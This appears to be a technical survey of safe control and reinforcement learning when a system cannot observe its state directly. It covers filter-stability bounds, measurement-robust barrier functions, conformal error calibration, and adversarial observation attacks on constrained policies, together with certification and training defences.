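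The window leaves out everything that happened earlier, so the method needs an assumption about how quickly the past stops mattering, called filter stability. Take two robots with different histories and therefore different beliefs, b₁ and b₂, about the same kind of system. If both take the same action and receive the same observation, their new beliefs must be closer together by a fixed factor:

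‖b₁′ − b₂′‖ ≤ (1 − κ) ‖b₁ − b₂‖

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the distance at least halves at every step. After l shared steps, it is at most (1 − κ)ˡ times its original value, so an agent loses little by forgetting what happened before those steps.

If costs and rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, Zaccaria and colleagues prove that a policy's expected total in the window model differs from its true expected total by at most

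2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

With κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and l = 10, the error bound is about 0.195. The largest possible total is 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 10, so the error is at most 2% of the range. An agent can then satisfy the true cost limit by meeting a limit 0.195 lower in the window model, provided some policy can do so.

With l = 4, however, the bound is 12.5, which is more than the largest possible total, so it gives no information. Longer windows soon become impractical because the method stores a separate entry for each possible window. With five possible observations and four actions, there are 800,000 full windows of length 4 and about 50 trillion of length 10.

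Filter stability also fails for many hidden facts that matter for safety. According to Zaccaria and colleagues, it holds when the state changes randomly enough compared with how much the observations reveal. But a cracked relief line does not change at all. If the boiler's controller receives its only clue about the crack at the start, two controllers given opposite clues will always have different beliefs about the crack, and any finite window of recent observations will eventually exclude the clue.

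Even informative observations may not bring two beliefs closer together. Suppose one kitchen robot has received three more "hot" reports than "cool" ones and another has received five more. They assign probabilities of 88% and 99% to the pan being hot. One more "cool" report each lowers these to 64% and 97%, which widens the gap from 11 percentage points to 33.

The learning algorithm produces a long series of policies, raising a penalty on cost when the current policy exceeds the limit and lowering the penalty otherwise. Zaccaria and colleagues' guarantee for learning bounds the average cost over the whole series, so policies below the limit can offset one far above it. They point out that this guarantees neither safety at every stage of training nor the performance of the last policy.

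### The price of not seeing the state

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent earns 1 for each step at the goal and pays 1 for each step in an unsafe cell, with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.692 on the expected discounted cost. It does not see its position. It receives one of five reports, "safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal", and one time in ten the report is random. Its moves are also unreliable. After 10,000 rounds of learning, the averages were:

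| Window length l | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

A longer memory improved both reward and safety, but even with l = 4 the cost was about a third above the limit. In these runs, the agents aimed for the true limit without a margin, because the researchers did not assume they knew κ. In a separate test with l = 3, aiming for a lower limit reduced both the true cost and the reward.

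To measure how much the hidden position itself costs, Zaccaria and colleagues also computed policies from the full model of the grid:

| Policy | Sees its position? | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best within the limit | yes | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Best found within the limit | no | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Best found without a limit | no | 3.898 | 1.302 |

The policies without sight use the full belief, so their lower reward is not due to a short memory. The figure of 3.426 comes from an approximate planner, and the true optimum may be slightly higher. The figure also depends on averaging across runs. At the start of each run, the agent chooses at random between a policy that satisfies the limit and one that exceeds it.

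In this grid, hiding the agent's position lowers its reward by about 18% when it must obey the safety limit. The agent is often unsure which cell it is in, so it tends to move towards the boundary instead of through the central corridor. Removing the limit recovers only about two-thirds of the lost reward, so the agent still gets less reward than one that sees its position and obeys the limit, and its cost rises to almost twice the limit.

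## How do controllers allow for error in the estimated state?

Control engineers often allow for errors in a belief by replacing it with a single estimate of the state and a bound e on how far the estimate can be from the true state. This suits systems whose states are positions, speeds and angles, because no program could list their infinitely many possible states. The set of states within a distance e of the estimate replaces the belief support as the set of states the system may be in.

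### Barrier functions and value functions

For a continuous system, the designer writes the constraint as a function h(x) that is negative when the state x is unsafe and at least zero otherwise. For a vehicle approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. A control barrier function is an h for which the controller can always find an input u that satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it never falls below zero. A safety filter checks each proposed input against this condition and, if the input fails, substitutes the closest one that passes. Take a cart whose controller sets its speed directly, with α = 0.5 per second. The filter allows 2 m/s when the cart is 4 m from the wall and 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away.

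Distance alone is not enough for a car, which needs time to brake. The reachability value function looks ahead:

V(x) = max over inputs, min over disturbances and future times, of h

V is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have, starting from a given state, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The controller can keep the system safe if and only if V is at least zero in the starting state. For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed s and maximum deceleration b, V = d − s²/(2b), which is the gap left after an emergency stop.

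### The margin for error

A filter that assumes the estimate is exact can allow a crash. Suppose the cart's sensor always overstates the distance by 1 m. The filter then allows 2.5 m/s at a true distance of 4 m and still allows 0.5 m/s when the cart reaches the wall. A cart that starts 4 m away and drives at the permitted speed hits the wall after 3.2 seconds, even though every input passed the check.

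The basic repair takes two facts. The estimate x̂ is within e of the true state x, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. Together they give

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L × e

If the filter requires h(x̂) to be at least L × e, the true margin is therefore at least zero. The cart's h is a distance, so L = 1, and the filter limits the speed to α(d̂ − e), where d̂ is the estimated distance. Since d̂ − e never exceeds the true distance, the cart also satisfies the original condition at its true position. If the estimate is correct, the cart stops 1 m short of the wall.

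The car shows how this margin uses up room. Suppose it can brake at 4 m/s² and the estimated distance is 10 m. The highest speed at which V(x̂) still covers the error is:

| Error bound e | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 2 m | 8.0 m/s |
| 5 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 9 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 10 m | 0 |

If the car is travelling at 8 m/s and glare then raises the error bound from 2 m to 3 m, no action is guaranteed to avoid a crash. Stopping from that speed takes 8 m and the wall may be only 7 m away, so even full braking might not be enough. Errors in the speed estimate also matter, because a car estimated to be travelling at 8 m/s but actually travelling at 8.5 m/s needs about 1 m more to stop.

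An error in the estimated state is dangerous only if it makes the system look safer than it is. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this to reduce the safety margin, which has to cover only the largest such error. For example, if a sensor may place an obstacle up to 1 m too far away or 3 m too near, the controller needs a margin of 1 m, and a smaller one could allow a violation.

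### Measurement-robust barrier functions

In the cart's case, the filter can misjudge only how much margin is left. In general it can also misjudge how the margin is changing and what an input will do about it. Write ḣ as a(x) + b(x)u, where a is the rate at which the margin changes without any input and b is the effect of each unit of input. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, allowed for all three errors with the condition

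a(x̂) + b(x̂)u + α h(x̂) ≥ e × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|)

Here L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the fastest rates at which a, αh and b can change with the state. The last term grows with the size of the input, because a large input does more harm if its effect differs from what the filter calculated. For the cart, L₁ and L₃ are zero and the condition reduces to the speed limit α(d̂ − e).

Dean and colleagues assume a known error bound for every measurement. They prove that the true state never leaves the safe set if the controller always satisfies the condition and does not change its output abruptly. They also assume that a single measurement, such as one camera image, determines the state. The theorem therefore covers a system that reads its images inaccurately, but not one in which a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same image.

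At each state, some input satisfies the condition if the error is small enough. A state tolerates more error if the input has a strong and predictable effect there, or if the system would be safe without any input. Dean and colleagues suggest collecting more training images around states that tolerate little error.

The new filter was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. In one test, the measured tilt was wrong by a constant 0.2. In the other, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the tilt and position from a camera. The Segway left the safe set under a standard filter in both tests, but stayed inside it under the new one. Each result comes from a single run, and in the camera test the largest error under the new filter was 0.201, just above the 0.2 it allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly apply. A follow-up, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier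 Functions* (2021), combined the method with a precomputed set of recoverable states and kept a physical Segway safe.

When no input satisfies the condition, engineers often let the program violate it slightly, at a penalty. Dean and colleagues describe this relaxation and note that the relaxed controller may not enforce the constraint.

### When the margin is too cautious

The condition can also reject every input when a safe one exists. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example in which the state is a single number x, the safe set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the estimate is 1 with an error of up to 0.05. To satisfy the original barrier condition, a + bu + αh must be at least zero at the true state:

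| True x | Total without input | Effect of each unit of input | Total with u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.459 | −0.185 | 0.088 |
| 1.00 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 1.05 | −0.103 | 0.215 | 0.328 |

The input u = 2 works for every possible state. But the 2020 condition uses only the estimate, x = 1, where the input has no effect. The total there is 0.205 for any input, which is below the required margin, so no input satisfies the condition. Taking the worst value in each column separately also fails, because it combines the worst total without input, which occurs at 1.05, with the most harmful effect of a positive input, which occurs at 0.95. The system cannot be in both states at once.

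Tan and colleagues therefore require one input to satisfy the barrier condition at every state within the error bound. This is the continuous version of the rule for the boiler's relief lines, where one action had to be safe in every state of the support. They show that a small optimisation problem can check all of these infinitely many states when the possible pairs of values in the two middle columns form a simple shape, such as a polygon or an ellipse. If the shape is more complicated, the program can enclose it in a slightly larger simple one. The true state stays in the safe set if the error bound holds and there is always an input that satisfies the condition at every state within it.

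Sometimes the error bound is unknown. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a margin that depends on how strongly the input affects safety and on two settings that the designer chooses. The paper proves that the true state stays in the original safe set if the error is below some threshold, and in a larger set if the error is moderately above it. The controller can run without an error bound, but the designer still needs one to know which guarantee applies. For the cart, the larger set could include stopping half a metre past the line, which is acceptable only if the designer has drawn the line well short of the wall.

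Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor of half-width 1, with estimation errors that always made the robot appear further from the walls than it was. With a standard filter, the robot left the corridor even when the errors were as small as 0.1. With both settings at 2, it stayed safe but kept close to the centre and hardly followed its intended path. Higher settings do not always help, because they make the controller react sharply to small changes in the estimate.

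### Limited brakes and motors

The guarantees so far hold only if a suitable input is available, but a real motor or brake has a maximum force. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) address this with a backup controller, which performs a simple manoeuvre that the designer has already shown to be within the actuators' limits. For the car, this would be an emergency stop. The designer also chooses a small backup set, such as "stationary and clear of the wall", where this controller can keep the system indefinitely.

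While the system runs, the filter simulates a few seconds of the backup manoeuvre from the current estimate. The real manoeuvre would start from the true state and follow a somewhat different path, so the filter surrounds the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the real one. It then requires the whole tube to stay in the safe set and end in the backup set. The required margin at each point can be L times the tube's radius, the same rule as for the cart, applied to predicted states.

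The tube can widen quickly. If the current error is at most δ, the general bound on the tube's radius after τ seconds is δ × exp(λτ), where λ limits how fast nearby paths separate. With δ = 0.1 and λ = 1 per second, the bound is 0.74 after two seconds and 14.8 after five. van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may be impractical and derive tighter ones for linear systems and for backup controllers that draw nearby paths together.

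The method assumes a known error bound at every moment, bounded sensor noise and an exact model of the system's motion. Under these assumptions, if the first estimate passes the tube test, some controller within the actuators' limits keeps the true state safe at all later times. If the filter finds no input that satisfies its conditions, the system can switch to the backup manoeuvre.

One of the two simulations models a spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 0.1 radians per second. Its initial estimate may be wrong by 0.02, a fifth of the limit. A backup filter that treated the estimate as exact let the spacecraft exceed the limit, while the new filter kept it below. In the other simulation, a point mass stayed within the required 2 units of its starting area's centre. These runs illustrate the theorem but add little evidence about real hardware. Van Wijk and colleagues assumed the spacecraft's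 error bound instead of deriving it, and in the point-mass simulation they left out a term that the theorem requires.

### Learned margins

Requiring one input to suit every possible state is a problem when a robot faces an obstacle head-on. If the robot may be slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, steering left is correct in one case and wrong in the other. The filter may find only inputs that slow the robot down, so the robot may never reach its goal.

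*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise called the DMR filter. It assumes the worst possible state when it calculates how the margin would change without any input, but uses the estimated state to calculate the effect of steering. This lets the robot commit to one side of the obstacle. Once the filter has chosen an input, a program can calculate the most harm that an error in the estimated steering effect could do. If the input leaves enough margin to cover this harm, it satisfies the barrier condition at the true state. Otherwise, the robot has no guarantee of safety. The guarantee is hardest to obtain when the robot is directly in front of the obstacle, because the possible effects of steering differ most there.

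A second version, the NMR filter, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that computes a margin from the estimate and its error bound. The network first learns to reproduce the DMR filter's margins, then trains on simulated runs with penalties for collisions, large margins and departures from the intended input. The NMR filter is faster and less cautious than the DMR filter, but it has no formal guarantee, because the network may return too small a margin in unfamiliar situations.

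Rober and colleagues compared filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. With position errors of up to 0.3 m, they found the following over 1,000 runs per filter:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Safe runs that missed the time limit | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no allowance for error | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, low setting | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
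| Nanayakkara and colleagues, high setting | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Tan and colleagues | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Zero failures in 1,000 runs suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3% under the same conditions. The filter from Tan and colleagues was as safe as the new ones in this test, and its main disadvantage was its longer computing time. It did worse in a simpler simulation of a vehicle moving in two dimensions, where it often took much longer to get around the obstacle.

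Rober and colleagues also tested the NMR filter on a robot dog that crossed a room with two obstacles, using only its own motion sensors. Its estimate of the distance walked was up to 18% too low, and the researchers shifted its position estimate sideways by a further 15 cm. The dog stayed safe in seven of ten trials with a standard filter and in all ten with the NMR filter. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still occur under the standard one by chance about one time in ten. The researchers had also set the error bound to cover both the drift and the shift, and an engineer may not know the errors well enough to do that.

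### Conformal calibration

An engineer can sometimes derive the error bound from a sensor's specifications, but nobody can derive one for a typical neural network that estimates distance from images. Conformal calibration sets the bound from data instead. Suppose an engineer collects data from 99 test drives that were not used to train the network, measures the true distances with a more accurate instrument, and records the network's largest error in each drive. For a 5% error rate, the bound is the 95th smallest of these 99 errors.

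The 99 recorded errors and the error on the next drive make 100 errors in total. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th (largest), it has a 5% chance of ranking 96th or higher and so exceeding the bound. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but lower error rates need more data. A rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 drives, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest recorded error.

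In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) combine this bound with a value function. They run 500 simulated trips, record the largest error in each and take the 476th smallest of these, which is 0.0742. After adding a small allowance for error growth between sensor readings, they replace h at the estimate with the smallest h within the error radius, which in effect enlarges every obstacle. They then compute a value function over estimates, adapted so that a filter can use it like a barrier function.

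The controller guarantees a probability of at least 95% that the true state stays safe for the whole five-second trip. This guarantee requires the estimate to start in the region that the value function certifies, and relies on separate bounds on sensor noise and on how the estimator behaves. In the test, a simulated vehicle with noisy position readings passed between obstacles and reached its goal. Jahanshahi and Chen report a safety rate above 95% but don't give the exact figure.

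A 95% guarantee over five seconds is weak for a robot that works all day, because the risk can accumulate over the 720 five-second periods in each hour. The actual risk of collision may be much lower, because an estimation error above the bound does not necessarily cause one.

The guarantee also averages over trips, as a chance constraint averages over observations. If one trip in twenty is in fog, the bound could fail on every foggy trip and still meet the 5% target.

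### When the controller changes the errors

The counting argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent trips under the same conditions meet this requirement. The errors within one trip may depend on each other, because the method treats the whole trip as a single item. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the bound can fail more often than intended if conditions change. Winter weather or an attacker who starts to alter the images would break exchangeability.

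The controller can also make the error bound invalid, because its actions determine which states the system visits. Suppose the engineer calibrates the cart's camera with a cautious controller that stops 3 m from the wall, and obtains a bound of 0.3 m. A new filter uses this bound to let the cart drive much closer, where the wall fills the image and the errors reach 0.6 m. The calibration data contain no images taken that close to the wall, so the cart may hit it even though the engineer calculated the bound correctly.

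Jahanshahi and Chen therefore collect their calibration trips with the same controller and filter that they will use later. The error bound affects the filter and the filter affects the errors, so they repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing. Their test does not show how well this works. The input affects the vehicle's state and its estimate equally, so the errors would have been the same under any controller.

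*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with the circularity by adding an offset to the bound each time the controller changes. If the old bound is 0.3 m and the change can add at most 0.1 m to the error score from any starting point, the new bound is 0.4 m. The engineer must use knowledge of the system to obtain a valid limit on the effect of the change.

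*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates separately for different regions of the state space and allows for differences within each region. It assumes that the new controller changes how often the system visits each state, but not the distribution of errors in that state. The cart meets this assumption if the camera's errors at a given distance from the wall always have the same distribution. But the engineer still needs calibration data from close to the wall, and collecting them requires driving the cart there before there is a valid error bound for that region.

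Other methods give more weight to calibration data that resemble what the new controller will encounter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the quantities these methods need are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data such as camera images.

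## How can false observations make a safe policy violate its constraint?

A calibrated error bound is valid only if future errors resemble those in the calibration data. Someone who tampers with a camera feed can choose the errors, and will choose the most harmful ones. The changes to the images can be tiny, because a neural network may respond very differently to two images that look identical to a person.

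### The attack model

At each step the environment produces an observation o, and the attacker replaces it with o + δ, so the policy receives only the altered version. The attacker can choose a new δ each time, but its size must stay within a bound ε. For images, ε usually limits the change to each pixel. With ε = 1/255, a pixel can become lighter or darker by at most one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which nobody would notice.

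The attacker can falsify observations but can't change the environment. The true state still evolves from the previous state and the action, so an attack does harm only by inducing a bad action. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the system enters an unsafe true state within a fixed number of steps. A rule about observations would be useless for judging success, because the attacker could supply observations that satisfy it.

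An agent under attack cannot compute its belief unless it knows the attacker's strategy, because there is no fixed probability of each observation in each state. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) proposes tracking the belief support, which the agent can still do. Suppose a cart moves forward exactly 1 m per step and an attacker can shift its position reading by up to 1 m. A reading of 5 m means the cart is between 4 and 6 m. One step later, it must be between 5 and 7 m. If the second reading is also 5 m, the cart must again be between 4 and 6 m, so only positions from 5 to 6 m remain possible.

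Sun and Zheng's agent then takes the action with the highest worst-case reward over the remaining states. A shield could use the same set to enforce a hard constraint, provided the modeller lists every altered observation as possible. The exact calculation is impractical for camera images, so Sun and Zheng use a neural network to generate possible states. These may not include the true state, so the method can't give an exact guarantee.

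### Why the best policy is easy to push over its limit

A policy that maximizes reward within a cost limit tends to leave no margin for error. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) study limits on expected cost. They call a problem "tempting" if some policy that exceeds the limit gets more reward than the best policy within it. They prove that in a tempting problem, the best policy within the limit has an expected cost equal to the limit.

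Suppose the cost limit is 5, one policy earns 100 at a cost of 3, and a tempting policy earns 120 at a cost of 23. An agent that picks the tempting policy at random in 10% of runs, and the first policy in the rest, has an average cost of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5 and earns 102 on average, so the first policy was not the best. Mixing in the tempting policy earns more whenever there is slack. The best policy therefore has no slack, and any attack that raises its average cost breaks the constraint. The rover in the rocky tunnel was in this position. This proof only applies when the constraint averages over runs. If the limit applies at every belief, the best policy may keep some slack.

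It follows that an attack which raises an agent's reward above the best permitted level must also make it break the limit. An operator who monitors only the reward would get no warning. Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots trained with a penalty for exceeding the cost limit. In the "Run" tasks a robot earns reward for speed but incurs costs for crossing a boundary or breaking a speed limit. In the "Circle" tasks it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the safe region. These are the averages under an attack that aims to raise reward:

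| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |

Reward rose in four of the six tasks while costs increased sharply. Reward fell sharply in the other two, so the attack is not always hard to notice. An older attack, which tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible, often lowered reward without raising cost much. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent performing badly may stay away from the dangerous regions.

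Random noise also tends to hurt the task more than safety. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated car trained with a similar cost penalty. Adding random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range raised the share of runs in which the car failed its task from 10% to 83%, and the share in which it broke the safety limit from 4% to 18%. A deliberate attack can make a controller dangerous without first making it fail visibly, so tests with random noise can mislead people into expecting a visible failure first.

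### How much damage can a small change do?

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from altering a single observation. If the attacker alters only what the policy receives in state s, the expected total cost from s onwards rises by at most

2Lε × (pC + γC ÷ (1 − γ))

L measures how abruptly the policy changes with its input. An alteration of size ε can shift at most Lε of the policy's probability from some actions to others. C is the largest cost of one step, γ is the discount factor, and p is the highest probability, under any action, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The bracket is the most a wrong action could cost. The immediate cost is at most pC on average, and the later cost is at most C per step, which adds up to γC ÷ (1 − γ) after discounting.

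With L = 0.5, ε = 0.1, p = 0.2, C = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is

2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.2 + 9) = 0.92

The largest possible total cost is 10, so one altered observation can add at most about 9% of that. Nearly all of this increase comes from the later steps. Liu and colleagues conclude from the term with p that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but following it lowers the bound only slightly, to 0.90 even if no action could lead to an unsafe state at the next step.

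If the attacker alters every observation, the expected total cost is at most

κ + 2LεC × (1 ÷ (1 − γ) + 4γLε ÷ (1 − γ)²) × (p + γ ÷ (1 − γ))

where κ is the cost limit that the policy satisfies without an attack, and p is now the highest value in any state. The same numbers give κ + 25.8, which is more than the largest possible total and so says nothing. With ε = 0.01 the bound is κ + 1.1, and a designer could allow for it by training the policy to a limit 1.1 lower. A policy that changes ten times more gradually would achieve the same, because only the product Lε matters. The designer would still have to establish L for the trained network.

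### Certifying a policy before it drives

Wu and colleagues seek a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average cost. They look for the largest ε at which no attack can make the system enter an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

They first split the policy into two networks, a design they call partially supervised reinforcement learning. Training requires access to the true state, which a simulator can provide. The first network learns to predict the state from the image, with the true state used to correct its errors. The second learns by trial and reward to choose an action from the predicted state. In use, the system has only the image, so it acts on the predicted state. People can compare this prediction with the real road, which they can't do with a single network that turns pixels directly into steering commands.

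To certify a policy for a particular ε, a program starts from a known state and works as follows:

1. For the current image, calculate the lowest and highest value that any permitted alteration could give each predicted variable.
2. For each action, calculate the range of values that the second network could assign to it across those predictions. Rule out an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
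3. Simulate each remaining action to get the next true state and its image, and repeat from step 1 until the time horizon.
4. If any simulated state is unsafe, refuse the certificate for this ε.

The result is a tree of everything an attacker could bring about. For example, suppose a car can keep its speed, slow down or change lane, and always takes the action with the highest value. At one moment the ranges might be:

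| Attack bound ε | Keep speed | Slow down | Change lane | Actions an attacker might induce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 8.0 to 8.6 | 7.1 to 7.7 | 6.0 to 6.9 | keep speed |
| 2/255 | 7.4 to 9.0 | 6.8 to 8.1 | 5.5 to 7.2 | keep speed, slow down |
| 3/255 | 6.7 to 9.5 | 6.3 to 8.6 | 5.0 to 7.6 | all three |

At 1/255 the program only has to simulate keeping speed. At 2/255 it must add a branch that covers slowing down and everything an attacker could induce afterwards. If neither branch contains a collision, but changing lane would hit a car alongside, the certificate is 2/255. The program tries increasing values of ε and keeps the tree from each value to the next, so it explores only the new branches.

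The certificate is sound if steps 1 and 2 never rule out an action that an attacker could induce. The tree then contains every state the attacker can reach, so if none is unsafe, no attack within the certified bound can succeed before the horizon. If the steps also never keep an action that an attacker could not induce, the certified bound is below the true bound by no more than the gap between successive values of ε. In practice, programs that analyse neural networks often overestimate the ranges, so the certified bound may be smaller than it could be, but the certificate is still sound.

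The certificate applies only under three assumptions. The simulator must be able to produce the next state and its image for any state and action, the environment must be deterministic (each action has a single outcome), and the program must know the starting state. Wu and colleagues point out that simulating transitions is a weaker requirement than the full mathematical model that verification usually needs. Determinism is a stronger assumption on a road. The other cars in their highway scenario travel at constant speed, but a real driver may brake, which creates a branch missing from the tree.

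The experiments covered a three-lane highway, a two-way road and a motorway exit, with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. The program explored less than 5% of the full tree at the shortest horizon and less than 0.001% at the longest. This makes the method computationally practical, but a small tree does not by itself indicate safety, because the search also stops as soon as it finds an unsafe state.

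The training method made a large difference. Ordinary training produced networks that drove well but had no useful certificates, and adding attacked images to the training did not fix this. The most consistent method first adjusts both networks so that the preferred action still ranks first under the worst-case ranges, then adjusts the predictor so that even its worst-case predictions stay close to the true state. This method combined high reward with meaningful certificates in all three scenarios. A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists, because the calculated ranges may be too wide.

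### Filtering under attack

Unlike a certificate, a safety filter can correct a bad action, but it too depends on observations. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026) corrupted the distances that several filters received on a simulated humanoid robot, without changing the true positions of the robot or the obstacles. Added noise made the robot collide much more often under a filter that steers it away from obstacles with artificial repulsive forces, but had little effect on a filter based on barrier functions. When the distances were delayed instead, the repulsive filter had the fewest collisions. The researchers call these results preliminary because they tested only one benchmark task.

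*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a safety filter that accounts for attacks on images. When an altered image arrives, the true image must be within ε of it. A verification program calculates the range of estimates that the state-estimating neural network could give for all such images. The filter widens this range by the network's ordinary error, measured beforehand, to get a set of possible true states. It then checks the proposed action using a reachability value function, which indicates whether the system can still be kept safe from a given state. If the action could lead to an unrecoverable state from any state in the set, under any permitted disturbance, the filter replaces it with the action that has the best worst-case outcome.

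The theorem behind GUARDIAN covers systems with a single control input, such as a rudder angle, that start in a recoverable state. It also requires that:

- near the boundary of the recoverable states, moving the control in one direction helps, or at least does no harm, in every state of any connected region without gaps or dents;
- whenever the filter intervenes, every possible state is either inside one such region or so safe that no input could make it unrecoverable at the next step.

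An engineer can check the first condition in advance, but software must check the second while the system runs, because the size of the set depends on the image. If both conditions hold, the true state always remains recoverable.

This is true even when no input is safe for every state in the set. Suppose an aircraft is near the left edge of a runway and steering right helps at every possible position. The filter then applies full right rudder. Some rudder angle keeps the aircraft safe from its true position, and full right rudder is at least as far to the right, so it is at least as safe. This argument fails for the boiler with a cracked relief line, because opening line A helps in one possible state and causes an accident in the other.

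Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from images of 8 × 16 pixels, and the aircraft had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. With ε = 0.021, an attack sent the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, while the filtered one stayed on. For a few metres, the set of possible positions extended beyond the edge. The filter commanded a full right turn, and all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the images stayed on the runway. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for ten decisions per second.

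Calculating the error for each image also has an advantage over using one bound everywhere. In a test on a system with one state variable, sensor errors mattered much more near the lower safety limit than near the upper one. GUARDIAN kept extra distance only from the lower limit, while the robust barrier filter from Nanayakkara and colleagues kept the same distance from both. An adaptive version of that filter crossed the lower limit. When the researchers doubled ε, the measurement-robust condition from Dean and colleagues had no solution, but GUARDIAN still kept the system safe.

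The main computational obstacle is calculating the value function. A program usually does this on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The guarantee also covers only image changes of up to ε, the limit the engineer assumed, and the filter's calculation would not reveal that an attacker had exceeded it.

### Training against attacks

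Another approach is to attack the policy during training so that it learns to stay safe. Liu and colleagues trained robots this way, gradually strengthening the attacks. The gradual increase helps because, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn, while weak ones give little protection.

For Car-Run, training against reward-raising attacks cut the cost under the same kind of attack from 184 to 0.04, and the car earned 11% less reward when nobody attacked it. For Car-Circle, the cost fell from 89 to 1.7, but the car lost 39% of its normal reward. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising a policy for responding differently to altered and unaltered observations. This smoothness penalty worked poorly, and in one version Car-Circle still had a cost of 91 under a cost-raising attack.

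Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, reached the opposite result with controllers that Liu and colleagues had released. Their attacker had no access to the controller's internals. With ε = 0.10, the average costs were:

| Defence during training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
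|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Reward-raising attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Cost-raising attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Smoothness penalty, best version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0 |

On Drone-Run, the controllers trained against attacks did worse than the undefended one. The smoothness defence protected the drone but roughly halved its normal reward, from 1,137 to 553. The two papers gave the attacker different information and used alterations of different sizes. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the drones, so the later test may have gone beyond what the controllers had trained for. Fan and colleagues also tested only one controller for each defence and task. These results suggest that a controller's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will withstand another.

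Fan and colleagues also attacked a small physical robot driving around an indoor track. They altered the internal encoding of its camera image, not the scene in front of the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of 20 runs without an attack and none of five with random changes of the same maximum size. In one of their driving simulations, the attack lowered reward only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7, but raised the average number of speeding violations per run from 0.01 to 11.93.

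The total cost can understate the damage when a run ends early. On Drone-Circle, the cost per step nearly tripled between the weakest and strongest attacks that Fan and colleagues tried. But the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and the shorter runs had less time to accumulate cost.

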